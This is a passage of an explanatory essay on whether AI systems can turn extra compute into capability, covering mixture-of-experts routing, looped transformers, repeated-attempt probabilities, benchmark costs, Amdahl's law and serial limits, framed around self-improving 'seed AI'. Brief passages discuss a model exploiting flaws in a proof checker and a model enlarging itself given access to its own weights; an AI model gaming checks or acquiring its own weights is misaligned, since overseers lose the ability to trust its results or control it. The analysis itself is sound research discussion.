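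### From one problem to one ability

A customer could run every geometry question at the highest effort level and everything else at the lowest. This would direct computing power to an ability in a loose sense, because geometry would get more of it. But the sorting would happen outside the model, and the extra computation would use the same weights that the model uses for history and French.

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through every layer once, so a comma gets about as much computation as a token that is crucial to a proof. A longer chain of thought adds tokens, but as *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out, each one still goes through the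 same number of layers.

The abilities share these weights too. Training adjusts the whole network to predict every kind of text and does not set aside a region for geometry. Some weights probably matter more for geometry than others, but if researchers found them and ran them on ten times as many processors, the processors would do the same calculations, only sooner. To give better answers, the network would have to do different or additional operations. This requires running more steps or adding weights, and new weights are of little use until someone trains them.

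Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, seem to contain separate modules. Each feed-forward part of the model consists of several smaller networks called experts. A small network called a router scores each expert for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. A layer might have 64 experts and use two of them for each token. This lets developers build a model with a very large number of weights while using only a fraction of them at each step, so *N* in the formula above counts only the weights in use.

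The router in a mixture-of-experts model chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so a single sentence about triangles passes through many different experts. Nobody assigns the experts to subjects such as law or chemistry. The router learns whatever division of work helps the model predict the next token, and this may follow punctuation or the indentation of code rather than anything people would call an ability. Developers also commonly train the router to spread tokens evenly, because an idle expert wastes memory, and this works against keeping an expert for a rare skill. Some experts may still handle more code than poetry, but the attention parts are usually common to all tokens, so enlarging one busy expert would enlarge only part of what the model uses for programming.

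Systems assembled from several programs do have separate modules. AlphaGeometry2's engineers could give its symbolic engine more time without changing its language model. A language model that can run a chess program or an algebra system is also part of a modular system, and giving the chess program more compute improves only the chess moves. Yudkowsky's idea of moving power between subsystems fits these combinations much better than a single neural network.

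### Running layers again

A different kind of network can spend more computation on a token without writing more text. It sends the token's internal state through the same block of layers several times. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* describes a version with three parts. The first turns the input into an initial state *H*<sup>(0)</sup>. The core then updates this state *T* times,

$$H^{(t+1)} = f_\theta\left(H^{(t)}, e_t\right)$$

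where θ stands for the core's weights and *e<sub>t</sub>* tells the core which step it is on. The last part turns the final state into a prediction. The weights are the same at every step, so an operator can raise *T* from 8 to 16 and roughly double the core's computation without adding a single weight. The steps are serial work.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a larger language model of this type. Latent reasoning takes place in the network's internal numbers, without words. They reported that additional loops dramatically improved performance on reasoning tasks, and that the model needed no specialised training examples to use them. They also found that the internal state settled sooner in some contexts than in others. A system could in principle use this to stop early on easy tokens and continue on hard ones, instead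 of spending the same amount of computation on every token.

Geiping and colleagues called their models a proof of concept and had trained only one at scale. The Universal Transformer of 2019 had already reused its layers and learned when to halt. Later work includes LoopFormer (2026), a looped transformer with adjustable depth, and *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026). The commercial effort levels described earlier control how many tokens a model uses, not how many times it loops through its layers.

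Loops run the whole block of layers more times, whichever ability is needed to process the token. They are therefore another way to use more computing power on a problem, or on a small part of one, without adding to the knowledge stored in the network.

### Enlarging a trained network

Yudkowsky's 1998 claim was about more neurons, and engineers can add the equivalent to a network that has already been trained. Suppose a neuron has an output *h*, which the next layer multiplies by a weight *w*. An engineer can make a copy of the neuron and halve both outgoing weights. The next layer then receives

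$$\frac{w}{2}h + \frac{w}{2}h = wh$$

which is exactly what it received before. A technique called Net2Net uses this trick to make a network wider. It can also make a network deeper by inserting a layer that at first passes its input on unchanged. In a similar way, developers can copy a feed-forward part several times and add a router to turn an ordinary transformer into a mixture of experts.

Just after an engineer enlarges a network by copying some of its neurons, the network gives the same answers as before but uses more computation. It has gained only the capacity to learn more, which further training has to make use of. Before that training, the engineer has to make the copied neurons slightly different from each other, because identical copies would receive identical corrections and never learn to do different things.

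Engineers can choose which layers of a model to enlarge, but a layer doesn't correspond to a particular ability. They can target an ability only by choosing the material for the training that follows, and that training normally also changes weights that other abilities depend on.

### How much of the early picture exists

Directing more computing power to a chosen problem, the most familiar part of the early picture, is now an ordinary product feature. AI systems can use a hundred times as much computation on one problem as on another, and can use extra processors to run more attempts or more agents. A data centre can also move chips between jobs within moments. Models have some of Aisa's skill, since they think longer about harder questions and can hand parts of a task to copies of themselves, although they learned these habits in training.

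Companies and their customers set the effort levels, the token limits and the number of agents, and they pay for the hardware. Developers enlarge the network and retrain it between versions of a model. A model that writes code could carry out many of the technical steps, but only if it had access to its own weights and enough chips, which a customer's application doesn't provide.

An ordinary language model has no module like the one Yudkowsky wanted to enlarge in 1998. It has no "geometry" part, for example, to which someone could add neurons without changing the rest. It also can't temporarily shift processing power from French to arithmetic, because both use the same weights.

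## How much does extra thinking on one problem buy?

A model usually does better when it works longer on a problem or attempts it many times, but each further increase in compute tends to help less than the one before. How quickly the gains shrink depends mainly on how likely the model is to solve the problem in a single attempt. Repeated attempts show this most clearly, because their gains can be calculated with a short formula.

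### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* each time it tries, and the software starts every attempt afresh, so that no attempt affects another. The model fails on all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An extra attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so the *k*th attempt adds *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> to the chance of success. If *p* is 0.1, the first attempt adds 10 percentage points, the tenth adds about 3.9, and the fiftieth adds about 0.06.

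The table below applies the formula to three problems and then averages the results, as if the three made up a very small test.

| Attempts | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 22.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 0% | 54.4% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0% | 66.7% |

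The model needs seven attempts for an even chance of solving the problem with *p* = 0.1, and 693 for the one with *p* = 0.001. When *p* is 0, no number of attempts helps. This can happen if the solution needs an idea that the model never produces, or a proof longer than it can write. A thousand copies of a model share the same blind spots, which appear in the formula as a low *p*.

In practice, a very small *p* is hard to tell from zero. After 100 attempts at the problem with *p* = 0.001, the model would still have no solution about nine times in ten, and the person paying for the attempts wouldn't know whether to continue or give up.

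### Why average scores rise slowly

In the last column of the table, each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 12 and 19 points. No single problem improves this steadily. The early gains come from the easy problem, and the later ones from the hard problem, once the easy one's score can't rise any further.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the same idea to explain a pattern in real test results. When a model makes *k* attempts at every problem in a test, its average success rate often follows

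$$-\log(\text{average success rate}) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the test. A relation of this form is a power law. Once the success rate is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. If *b* is 0.3, ten times as many attempts roughly halve that share, and halving it again takes another ten times as many.

This was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially, which is much faster. With *p* = 0.5, that chance is about one in a thousand after ten attempts and one in a million after twenty.

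The explanation lies in the mixture of easy and hard problems. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems at every value of *p* between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

so 10% of the problems remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99, and 0.1% after 999. The model soon solves the easy problems, and those that remain are mostly ones with a tiny *p*. If more of the problems are crowded near zero, the average improves even more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent *b* appears if the density of problems near zero is proportional to *p*<sup>*b*−1</sup>, and, under mild assumptions, only then.

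They checked this with the Pythia family of language models on 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics test. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average failure rate across problems followed a power law. They also showed that estimating how many problems have a very small *p* can predict the later returns. In simulated tests, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute than fitting a curve to the average scores.

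Much of their data came from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and found that it kept rising as the number of attempts increased by a factor of up to about 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time.

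After 250 attempts, 44% of the faults remained, so *p* must have been very small or zero for a large share of them. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them.

### Chess, Hex and weather forecasts

Computer chess showed diminishing returns long before language models did. Each extra move of lookahead multiplies the computation needed but raises playing strength only modestly, and the gain shrinks as the search gets deeper. Deep Blue could search far ahead partly because it examined many positions at once on parallel processors.

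*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examines chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, computing power accounted for half or more of the improvement over time. Each added unit had only a tiny effect, but the total effect was large because the computing power used in these fields had grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990. Over ten years, the lower rate multiplies computing power by about 25 and the higher rate by about 7,800. Moore's law made much of this growth affordable by lowering the price of each unit.

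These figures include the effects of changes to algorithms that people had to make to use the larger machines. Running the 1990 programs unchanged on later hardware would probably have produced smaller gains.

Controlled experiments are easier with Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used Hex to test AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves during a game. AlphaZero's performance rose smoothly with compute, and a simple formula gave the compute needed to reach a given level of play on a given board size.

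One possible explanation is that the number of strategies each player can choose from is proportional to its compute, and the player with the better strategy wins. If so, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins two games in three, and a player with ten times as much wins ten in eleven. Most of the advantage comes from the first few doublings. The smooth curves might be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

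The same experiments showed that training compute and search compute can replace each other, even though search seems to need much less. The explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play in all the positions that might arise. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* cites this work and an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, for the rough rule that 1,000 times as much inference compute brings the same gain as 100 times as much training compute. Extra search can take less compute than extra training when a problem comes up once, but training soon takes less in total when a system uses the ability every day.

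### Scores, tokens and dollars

Ord found that giving recent language models 100 times as much inference compute often raises their score on a test from about 20% to about 80%. OpenAI's published chart of results on the AIME mathematics competition for o1, its first reasoning model, is one example. Anthropic's first reasoning model improved in almost exactly the same way on another version of that competition.

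An increase from 20% to 80% is large, but it averages 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or about nine points for each doubling. Ord thinks this is the steep middle of an S-shaped curve. Some combinations of model, method and test level off below 80% or improve more slowly. The curves on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots the same model at several reasoning levels, also typically flatten as thinking time grows.

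A test of o3, a later OpenAI model, shows what the upper end can look like. The test used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid of coloured squares. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compares two runs of a preview version of o3 on 100 private puzzles, one with 6 samples per puzzle and the other with 1,024.

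| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The second run used about 172 times as much compute and gained 11.8 points, or about five points for each tenfold increase. Seen another way, it roughly halved the share of puzzles that the model got wrong, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Whether that is worth the cost depends on the value of the remaining problems. For these puzzles it plainly was not, since ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one. (The costs for o3 are estimates that ARC Prize revised later, using the price of another OpenAI model.)

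ARC Prize later verified a score of 98% on the same benchmark for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 a puzzle. This beat the score from o3's larger run at about 1/8,800 of the price. The fall in price may be unusually steep because developers had time to prepare their models for puzzles of this kind, though the o3 preview had also trained on most of the public training puzzles. The comparison still shows that a better model can improve results much more than a large increase in thinking time.

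How a system organises its thinking also affects how well it performs for a given cost. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, puts the system in unfamiliar environments where it has to work out what to do. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with software that kept its earlier reasoning available. Presumably the second setup did better for less money because the model didn't have to work out again what it had already learned.

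### Sixty-eight open problems

Most tests stop being informative once models solve nearly all the questions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids this by using 68 conjectures that nobody had settled as of August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized all of them. Bloom, who maintains a website about Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

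Each model had to prove or disprove 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model settled five conjectures, which the table lists by their numbers on Bloom's website.

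| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, so about eleven times as much money brought two and a half times as many solutions. This comparison doesn't measure how returns change with spending, because the budgets and the agent's set-up varied, some conjectures received more attempts than others, and some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns against treating the extra results as a benchmark score.

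The budget in the main run was larger than Adamczewski and Bloom intended, because OpenAI had not yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra and their software used the price of an older model. Unsuccessful attempts actually cost $545 to $572. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true price, which excluded a $405 disproof of conjecture 1. But the model had paced its work using a tool that overstated how much money remained, and it might have behaved differently with the right figure.

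The results still show the mixture of difficulties that the formula describes. GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures on every attempt and three on some attempts. Of the other 63, it tried 56 between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about 3% of the time, so the typical chance was probably below 2%. A few of these conjectures could have had a much higher chance, because three failures in a row are common even when *p* is 0.2.

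By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month. Another system could therefore solve some problems that had looked hopeless for one model. To tell how much of this came from a better model and how much from more compute, we would need to know how much compute the successful and failed attempts used.

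### Picking out the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but users benefit only if a vote or a verifier picks out a correct one. This is why Brown and colleagues stressed programming and formal proof, where automatic verifiers exist and raising that chance directly improves performance.

Voting, which picks the most common answer, works poorly when the right answer is rare. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. In a thousand attempts, the wrong answer will almost certainly win the vote, even though the right one appears about a hundred times, and more attempts make that outcome even more likely.

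An imperfect checker has a similar weakness. If it accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability ε, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\varepsilon}$$

With *p* = 0.001 and a checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers, about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Making ten times as many attempts produces ten times as many accepted answers, both right and wrong, so the share stays at 9%. Extra compute helps here only if it goes into better checking.

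The checking may be weak on the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched through possible chains of thought while a second model evaluated them. It warned that these evaluations might be wrong on unfamiliar tasks, because a chain of thought, unlike a computer program, can't be run to see whether it works.

In the Erdős tests, Adamczewski and Bloom used a proof checker that accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the original statement and adds no assumptions beyond Lean's standard ones. The checker also rechecks the whole proof in a separate environment that the model cannot alter. These precautions matter more as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt has some small chance of exploiting a flaw in the checker, the chance that at least one attempt does so follows the same formula as the chance of a real solution.

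Reliable checking can also be expensive. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its proof in ordinary mathematical language took 18 pages. A later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had written in Lean. A model may therefore find a correct argument but use up its budget before it can write it in a form the checker accepts.

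The alternative is human judgement. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. No one could review 10,000 attempts at every problem this way. Even experts may disagree about which legal advice or research topic is best, so making many attempts helps much less with these tasks than with programming or mathematics.

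### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

If a perfect verifier checks every attempt, another independent attempt never lowers the chance of success. Extending a chain of reasoning can lower it, because a new step may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that some models became less accurate on some tasks as they reasoned for longer. Models remained accurate on standard arithmetic tests as their reasoning grew longer, so the researchers built five main tasks of their own to look for conditions where longer reasoning does harm. These included simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. The researchers counted a change in accuracy only if it exceeded 2% and the margins of error did not overlap.

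These tasks were chosen to reveal the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs in normal use. The researchers also tested an older set of tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and longer reasoning did little harm there. Apparently, the weaknesses that grow with a model's size can differ from those that grow with the length of its reasoning. The highest compute setting is therefore not necessarily the best, and the right length of reasoning may differ from task to task.

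Extremely long reasoning may also be hampered by the limit on how much text a model can read at once, which is about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that, the software has to replace earlier work with a summary. Ord guessed in a forum comment that returns would weaken somewhat at this point, but the published curves stop before reaching it. Ten agents with 900,000 tokens each would not fully avoid the problem, because they too could read only summaries of one another's work.

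### The objection from computational complexity

Extra compute may help little with some problems for mathematical reasons. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most experts believe that P is not equal to NP, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems have solutions that are easy to check, but no fast method solves every case. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this as an objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

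Suppose a planner has to make *n* yes-or-no decisions that satisfy a long list of conditions. Checking one plan is easy, but there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible plans, so the time needed to try them all grows exponentially, as it does in a plain chess search. A computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more decisions in the same time. Better methods are much faster on many cases, but all known methods take exponentially long on the worst ones. If becoming more intelligent depended on solving such problems exactly, even enormous amounts of hardware would add little.

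The usual reply is that useful intelligence needs good approximations more than exact solutions. Finding the shortest route through several hundred towns is one of these hard problems. If a detour through another town is never shorter than going direct, a fairly simple method always finds a route at most twice as long as the shortest, and practical programs usually come much closer. A delivery company can therefore save a lot of fuel without knowing the shortest route. The distinction between P and NP also concerns the hardest cases, and the cases people care about are often easier. Human brains presumably face the same mathematical limits, so the objection gives no reason to think that machines must stop near the human level.

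This reply is convincing for planning and design, but less so for mathematics, where an approximate proof is not a proof. Searching for a proof of limited length is itself a problem in NP, and some problems are hard even to approximate if P is not equal to NP. But GPT-6 Astra's training made some lines of argument much more likely than others, so it settled conjecture 74 without going through all possible proofs. This is how a model can have a useful value of *p* on a problem where blind search would be hopeless. The complexity objection shows that blind search scales badly, but not how far better guidance can go.

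### Is the cost of thinking a lasting burden?

In October 2025, Ord argued that extra thinking had become the main remaining way to get better results from more compute, and that it required a lot of compute. His argument concerns reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. In OpenAI's o1 chart, 100 times as much RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute.

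Ord also argued that much of the benefit of RL comes from enabling a model to use longer reasoning well. In one of his examples, the reasoning became about 30 times as long. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. He concluded that longer reasoning improves results by giving a model more time to solve a problem "rather than by increasing its intelligence".

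Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve, but adds that RL also lets models solve tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before. In the formula, RL can raise *p* from zero. The article also questions the figure of 10,000, because it comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis and because better RL methods can make the returns much steeper.

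Epoch AI's main objection is that the price of any fixed level of performance falls very roughly by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total price fell by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but warned that much of the progress in top scores had come from using more costly models. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them.

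Researchers also disagree about what rising costs mean. A post in Ord's series, which *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* introduces, suggests that the cost of AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that costs can rise simply because the model is doing a larger task. If a ten-hour task costs ten times as much as a one-hour task, the returns to thinking have not worsened. Redwood Research estimates that current models do tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and says this share has not risen as the models have improved.

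Ord mainly describes the newest achievements, while Epoch AI describes what the same achievements cost later, so both could be right. At Epoch AI's rate, a task that needs 100 times the normal amount of thinking today would fall to today's normal price in two to three years. Some customers can wait that long, but a system trying to improve itself would be working on problems that no cheaper model had yet solved, and would have to pay the full price at the time. The later fall in price would also come mostly from better models and chips, which someone has to develop first.

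## Which kinds of thinking cannot be sped up by adding processors?

Ten thousand separate attempts at a problem can run at once on ten thousand processors, but adding processors does not speed up a long argument in which each step uses the one before. Even someone who can pay for any amount of computation may have to wait for the result of such an argument. This limit matters for a seed AI because the hardware it could quickly buy or rent would mostly give it more processors, each about as fast as the ones it already has. Yudkowsky noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that even Intel's new chip factories had hardly raised serial speeds between 2004 and 2013.

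### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Suppose a job takes one hour on a single processor, and a fraction *f* of that hour is parallel work. The remaining fraction, 1 − *f*, is serial. On *n* processors, the serial part takes as long as before, while the parallel part takes *f*/*n* hours if it divides perfectly. The whole job now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*n* hours instead of one, so

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}$$

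This is Amdahl's law. If *f* is 0.95, ten processors make the job 6.9 times as fast, 100 make it 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 make it 19.6 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed 20, because the three minutes of serial work always remain. With 1,000 processors, shortening the serial part helps much more than adding hardware. Cutting it from 5% of the work to 2.5% would raise the speedup from 19.6 to 38.5.

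Sotala cites a reply that the computer scientist John Gustafson made in 1988. In practice, people with a larger computer give it a larger problem, and the parallel part grows with the data while the serial part stays the same. Suppose a weather forecast takes one hour on 1,000 processors, including three minutes of serial work. A single processor would need those three minutes plus 57 minutes for each of the 1,000 processors, or about 950 hours in total. If *s* is the serial share of the time on the large machine, then

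$$\text{scaled speedup} = s + (1-s)\,n$$

which is about 950 when *s* is 0.05 and *n* is 1,000.

The two formulas are consistent. Serial work takes up 5% of the running time on one processor in the first example, but 5% of the running time on 1,000 processors in the forecast. The forecast's serial work would take up only about 0.005% of the running time on one processor.

Amdahl's law applies when extra processors are needed to finish the same piece of thinking sooner, as when a mathematician needs a particular proof by tonight. Gustafson's formula applies when the time is fixed and the processors can be used to do more thinking, as when a planner with an hour can compare a thousand routes instead of ten. The planner gets a better answer only if some of the extra routes are worth considering, and the gains from making more attempts at one problem usually shrink as the number of attempts grows.

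### Problems that have to be worked through in order

Some jobs that look serial can be done in parallel. Adding up 1,048,576 numbers one after another takes over a million steps. With enough processors, a computer can add them in pairs, then keep adding the sums in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. Doubling the length of the list adds only one more round.

Other jobs don't seem to allow such a rearrangement. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each either on or off. An eight-entry table determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. With one processor per cell, a computer can update the whole row at once, however long it is. But each new row depends on the one before, and nobody knows a general method for reaching the thousandth row without working through nearly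 all the earlier ones.

Simulations of physical systems often have to be computed one step at a time. A formula gives the position of a single ball in empty space at any later time, without following its path. With many colliding balls, each collision affects which collisions happen next. Billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other can be set up to imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut for predicting them would also be a shortcut for running every program.

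Liu and colleagues define parallel and serial problems using circuits of logic gates, where the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is parallel if the circuit's longest chain of gates, or depth, can grow much more slowly, no faster than a power of the logarithm of the size. Otherwise, the problem is inherently serial. Extra hardware can sometimes replace depth, but the known ways of doing this can require an exponentially wider circuit, which soon becomes impossible to build.

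The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from its inputs. This is easy to do by working through the gates in order. A fast parallel method for it could be used to speed up every problem in P, the class of problems that a program can solve reasonably fast. Most experts think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The claim that some problems in P are inherently serial is therefore a conjecture, like the claim that P differs from NP.

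Like that belief, the conjecture is about the general case of a problem, so a parallel method might still solve most practical cases or give a good enough approximation.

### Serial steps in a language model

A transformer with 100 layers processes all the tokens of a question together, one layer at a time, so a longer question adds computation but does not lengthen the chain of sequential steps. When the model chooses the first token of its answer, that chain is only 100 layers long, with a few steps in each layer. Running the model on more chips does not lengthen the chain.

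William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in a single pass, only problems that constant-depth circuits can also solve. These circuits belong to a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, and their gates include one that turns on when most of its inputs are on.

Written reasoning gets around the limit because each token the model writes goes back into the first layer. After 10,000 tokens, a result may have passed through as many as a million layers in sequence. To find the thousandth row of Rule 110, the model could write out each row and use it to work out the next. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer that writes *T* tokens can compute anything a circuit of *T* gates can. They proved that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

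Repeating a computation does not always make it more serial in this sense. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps. Liu and colleagues proved that if one pass of the network is limited to TC<sup>0</sup>, a diffusion model with a fixed-size output remains within TC<sup>0</sup>, even with unlimited steps. The proof assumes the model is well trained and does not cover outputs that become more complex as the problem grows. In one diffusion model, image quality stops improving after about 300 steps.

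These limits are not fully proven. A single pass of a fixed-depth transformer provably stays within TC<sup>0</sup>, but it is only conjectured that TC<sup>0</sup> leaves out some problems in P. The claim that such a transformer cannot solve the circuit value problem depends on that conjecture. Liu and colleagues describe transformers as "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general, but their proof assumes the same conjecture. They also include mathematical questions among these problems, which is a hypothesis based on the similarity between a word problem's chain of calculations and a circuit. The theory concerns problems whose size grows without limit, so it can't be used to predict whether a 100-layer model can do a particular twelve-step calculation without writing anything down.

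Experiments show that how computation is arranged matters. In results Liu and colleagues took from other researchers, one long chain of reasoning scored higher on four mathematics tests than a vote among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. The comparison is somewhat unfair to parallel work, because a vote can discard a right answer that a verifier would have kept. In another experiment, where neural networks learned to control a simulated humanoid body, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096.

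### Losses in chess and in training

Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on speedup, because it assumes that the parallel work divides perfectly and that coordination takes no time. Engineers measure how close a program comes to ideal speedup by its parallel efficiency, which is the actual speedup divided by the number of processors. A program that runs six times as fast on eight processors has an efficiency of 75%.

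Chess programs lose efficiency when they run on more processors because good search is partly serial. Once a program has found a strong move, it can reject many alternatives without examining them fully. A second processor that starts on those alternatives at the same time doesn't have this result yet, so it stays busy but spends much of its time on positions that a single processor would have skipped.

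*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a chess machine that searched in parallel at several levels. In tests with 24 chess chips, the search averaged about 18 times the speed of a single chip in quiet positions, an efficiency of 75%. In positions with many long forced sequences, where each move largely dictates the reply, it averaged only about 7 times, or roughly 30%. For the full machine of 480 chips, indirect evidence suggested an efficiency of about 12% in quiet positions and 8% in those with many forced sequences. It therefore did the work of perhaps 40 to 60 perfectly efficient chips. Even at this low efficiency, the machine was strong enough to beat Kasparov.

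Training a neural network also combines parallel and serial work. At each step, the training program adjusts the weights using a batch of examples, which can be divided among processors. The steps must run one after another because each starts from the weights the previous step produced.

Larger batches reduce the number of steps a training run needs, but only up to a point. A small batch, like a small opinion poll, gives a rough estimate, in this case of the best direction in which to change the weights. Adding examples to the batch improves the estimate at first, but once the direction is clear, a larger batch gives almost the same answer and uses more computation.

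Sam McCandlish and other researchers at OpenAI described this trade-off in 2018. Let *S* be the number of steps needed to reach a certain level of performance and *E* the total number of examples processed. They found that, approximately,

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

where *S*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest possible number of steps, with enormous batches, and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest possible number of examples, with tiny ones. The critical batch size is *E*<sub>min</sub>/*S*<sub>min</sub>. At that size, training needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

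If a developer makes the batch ten times the critical size, training needs 1.1 times the minimum number of steps and 11 times the minimum number of examples. That is 45% fewer steps than training at the critical size, but 5.5 times as much computation. Enlarging the batch beyond the critical size can never double the speed of training, however much hardware is added.

The critical batch size varies widely between tasks, from tens of thousands of examples for recognising photographs to millions for learning the video game Dota 2. In 2024, Hanlin Zhang and others measured it for language models and found that it grew mainly with the amount of training data, and hardly at all with the size of the model. Training runs that use more data can therefore use more processors in parallel. An AI retraining itself on the same data could not count on finishing in a tenth of the time with ten times as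 many chips.

### One mind thinking for longer, or many minds at once

If memory is not a constraint, a processor 1,000 times as fast can do anything that 1,000 ordinary processors can do in the same time, by doing their jobs one after another. The ordinary processors can match the fast one only if the work can be divided among them. Serial speed is therefore more versatile than additional processors. Sotala points out that a mind with even a 10% speed advantage gains more than a month of extra thinking time per year.

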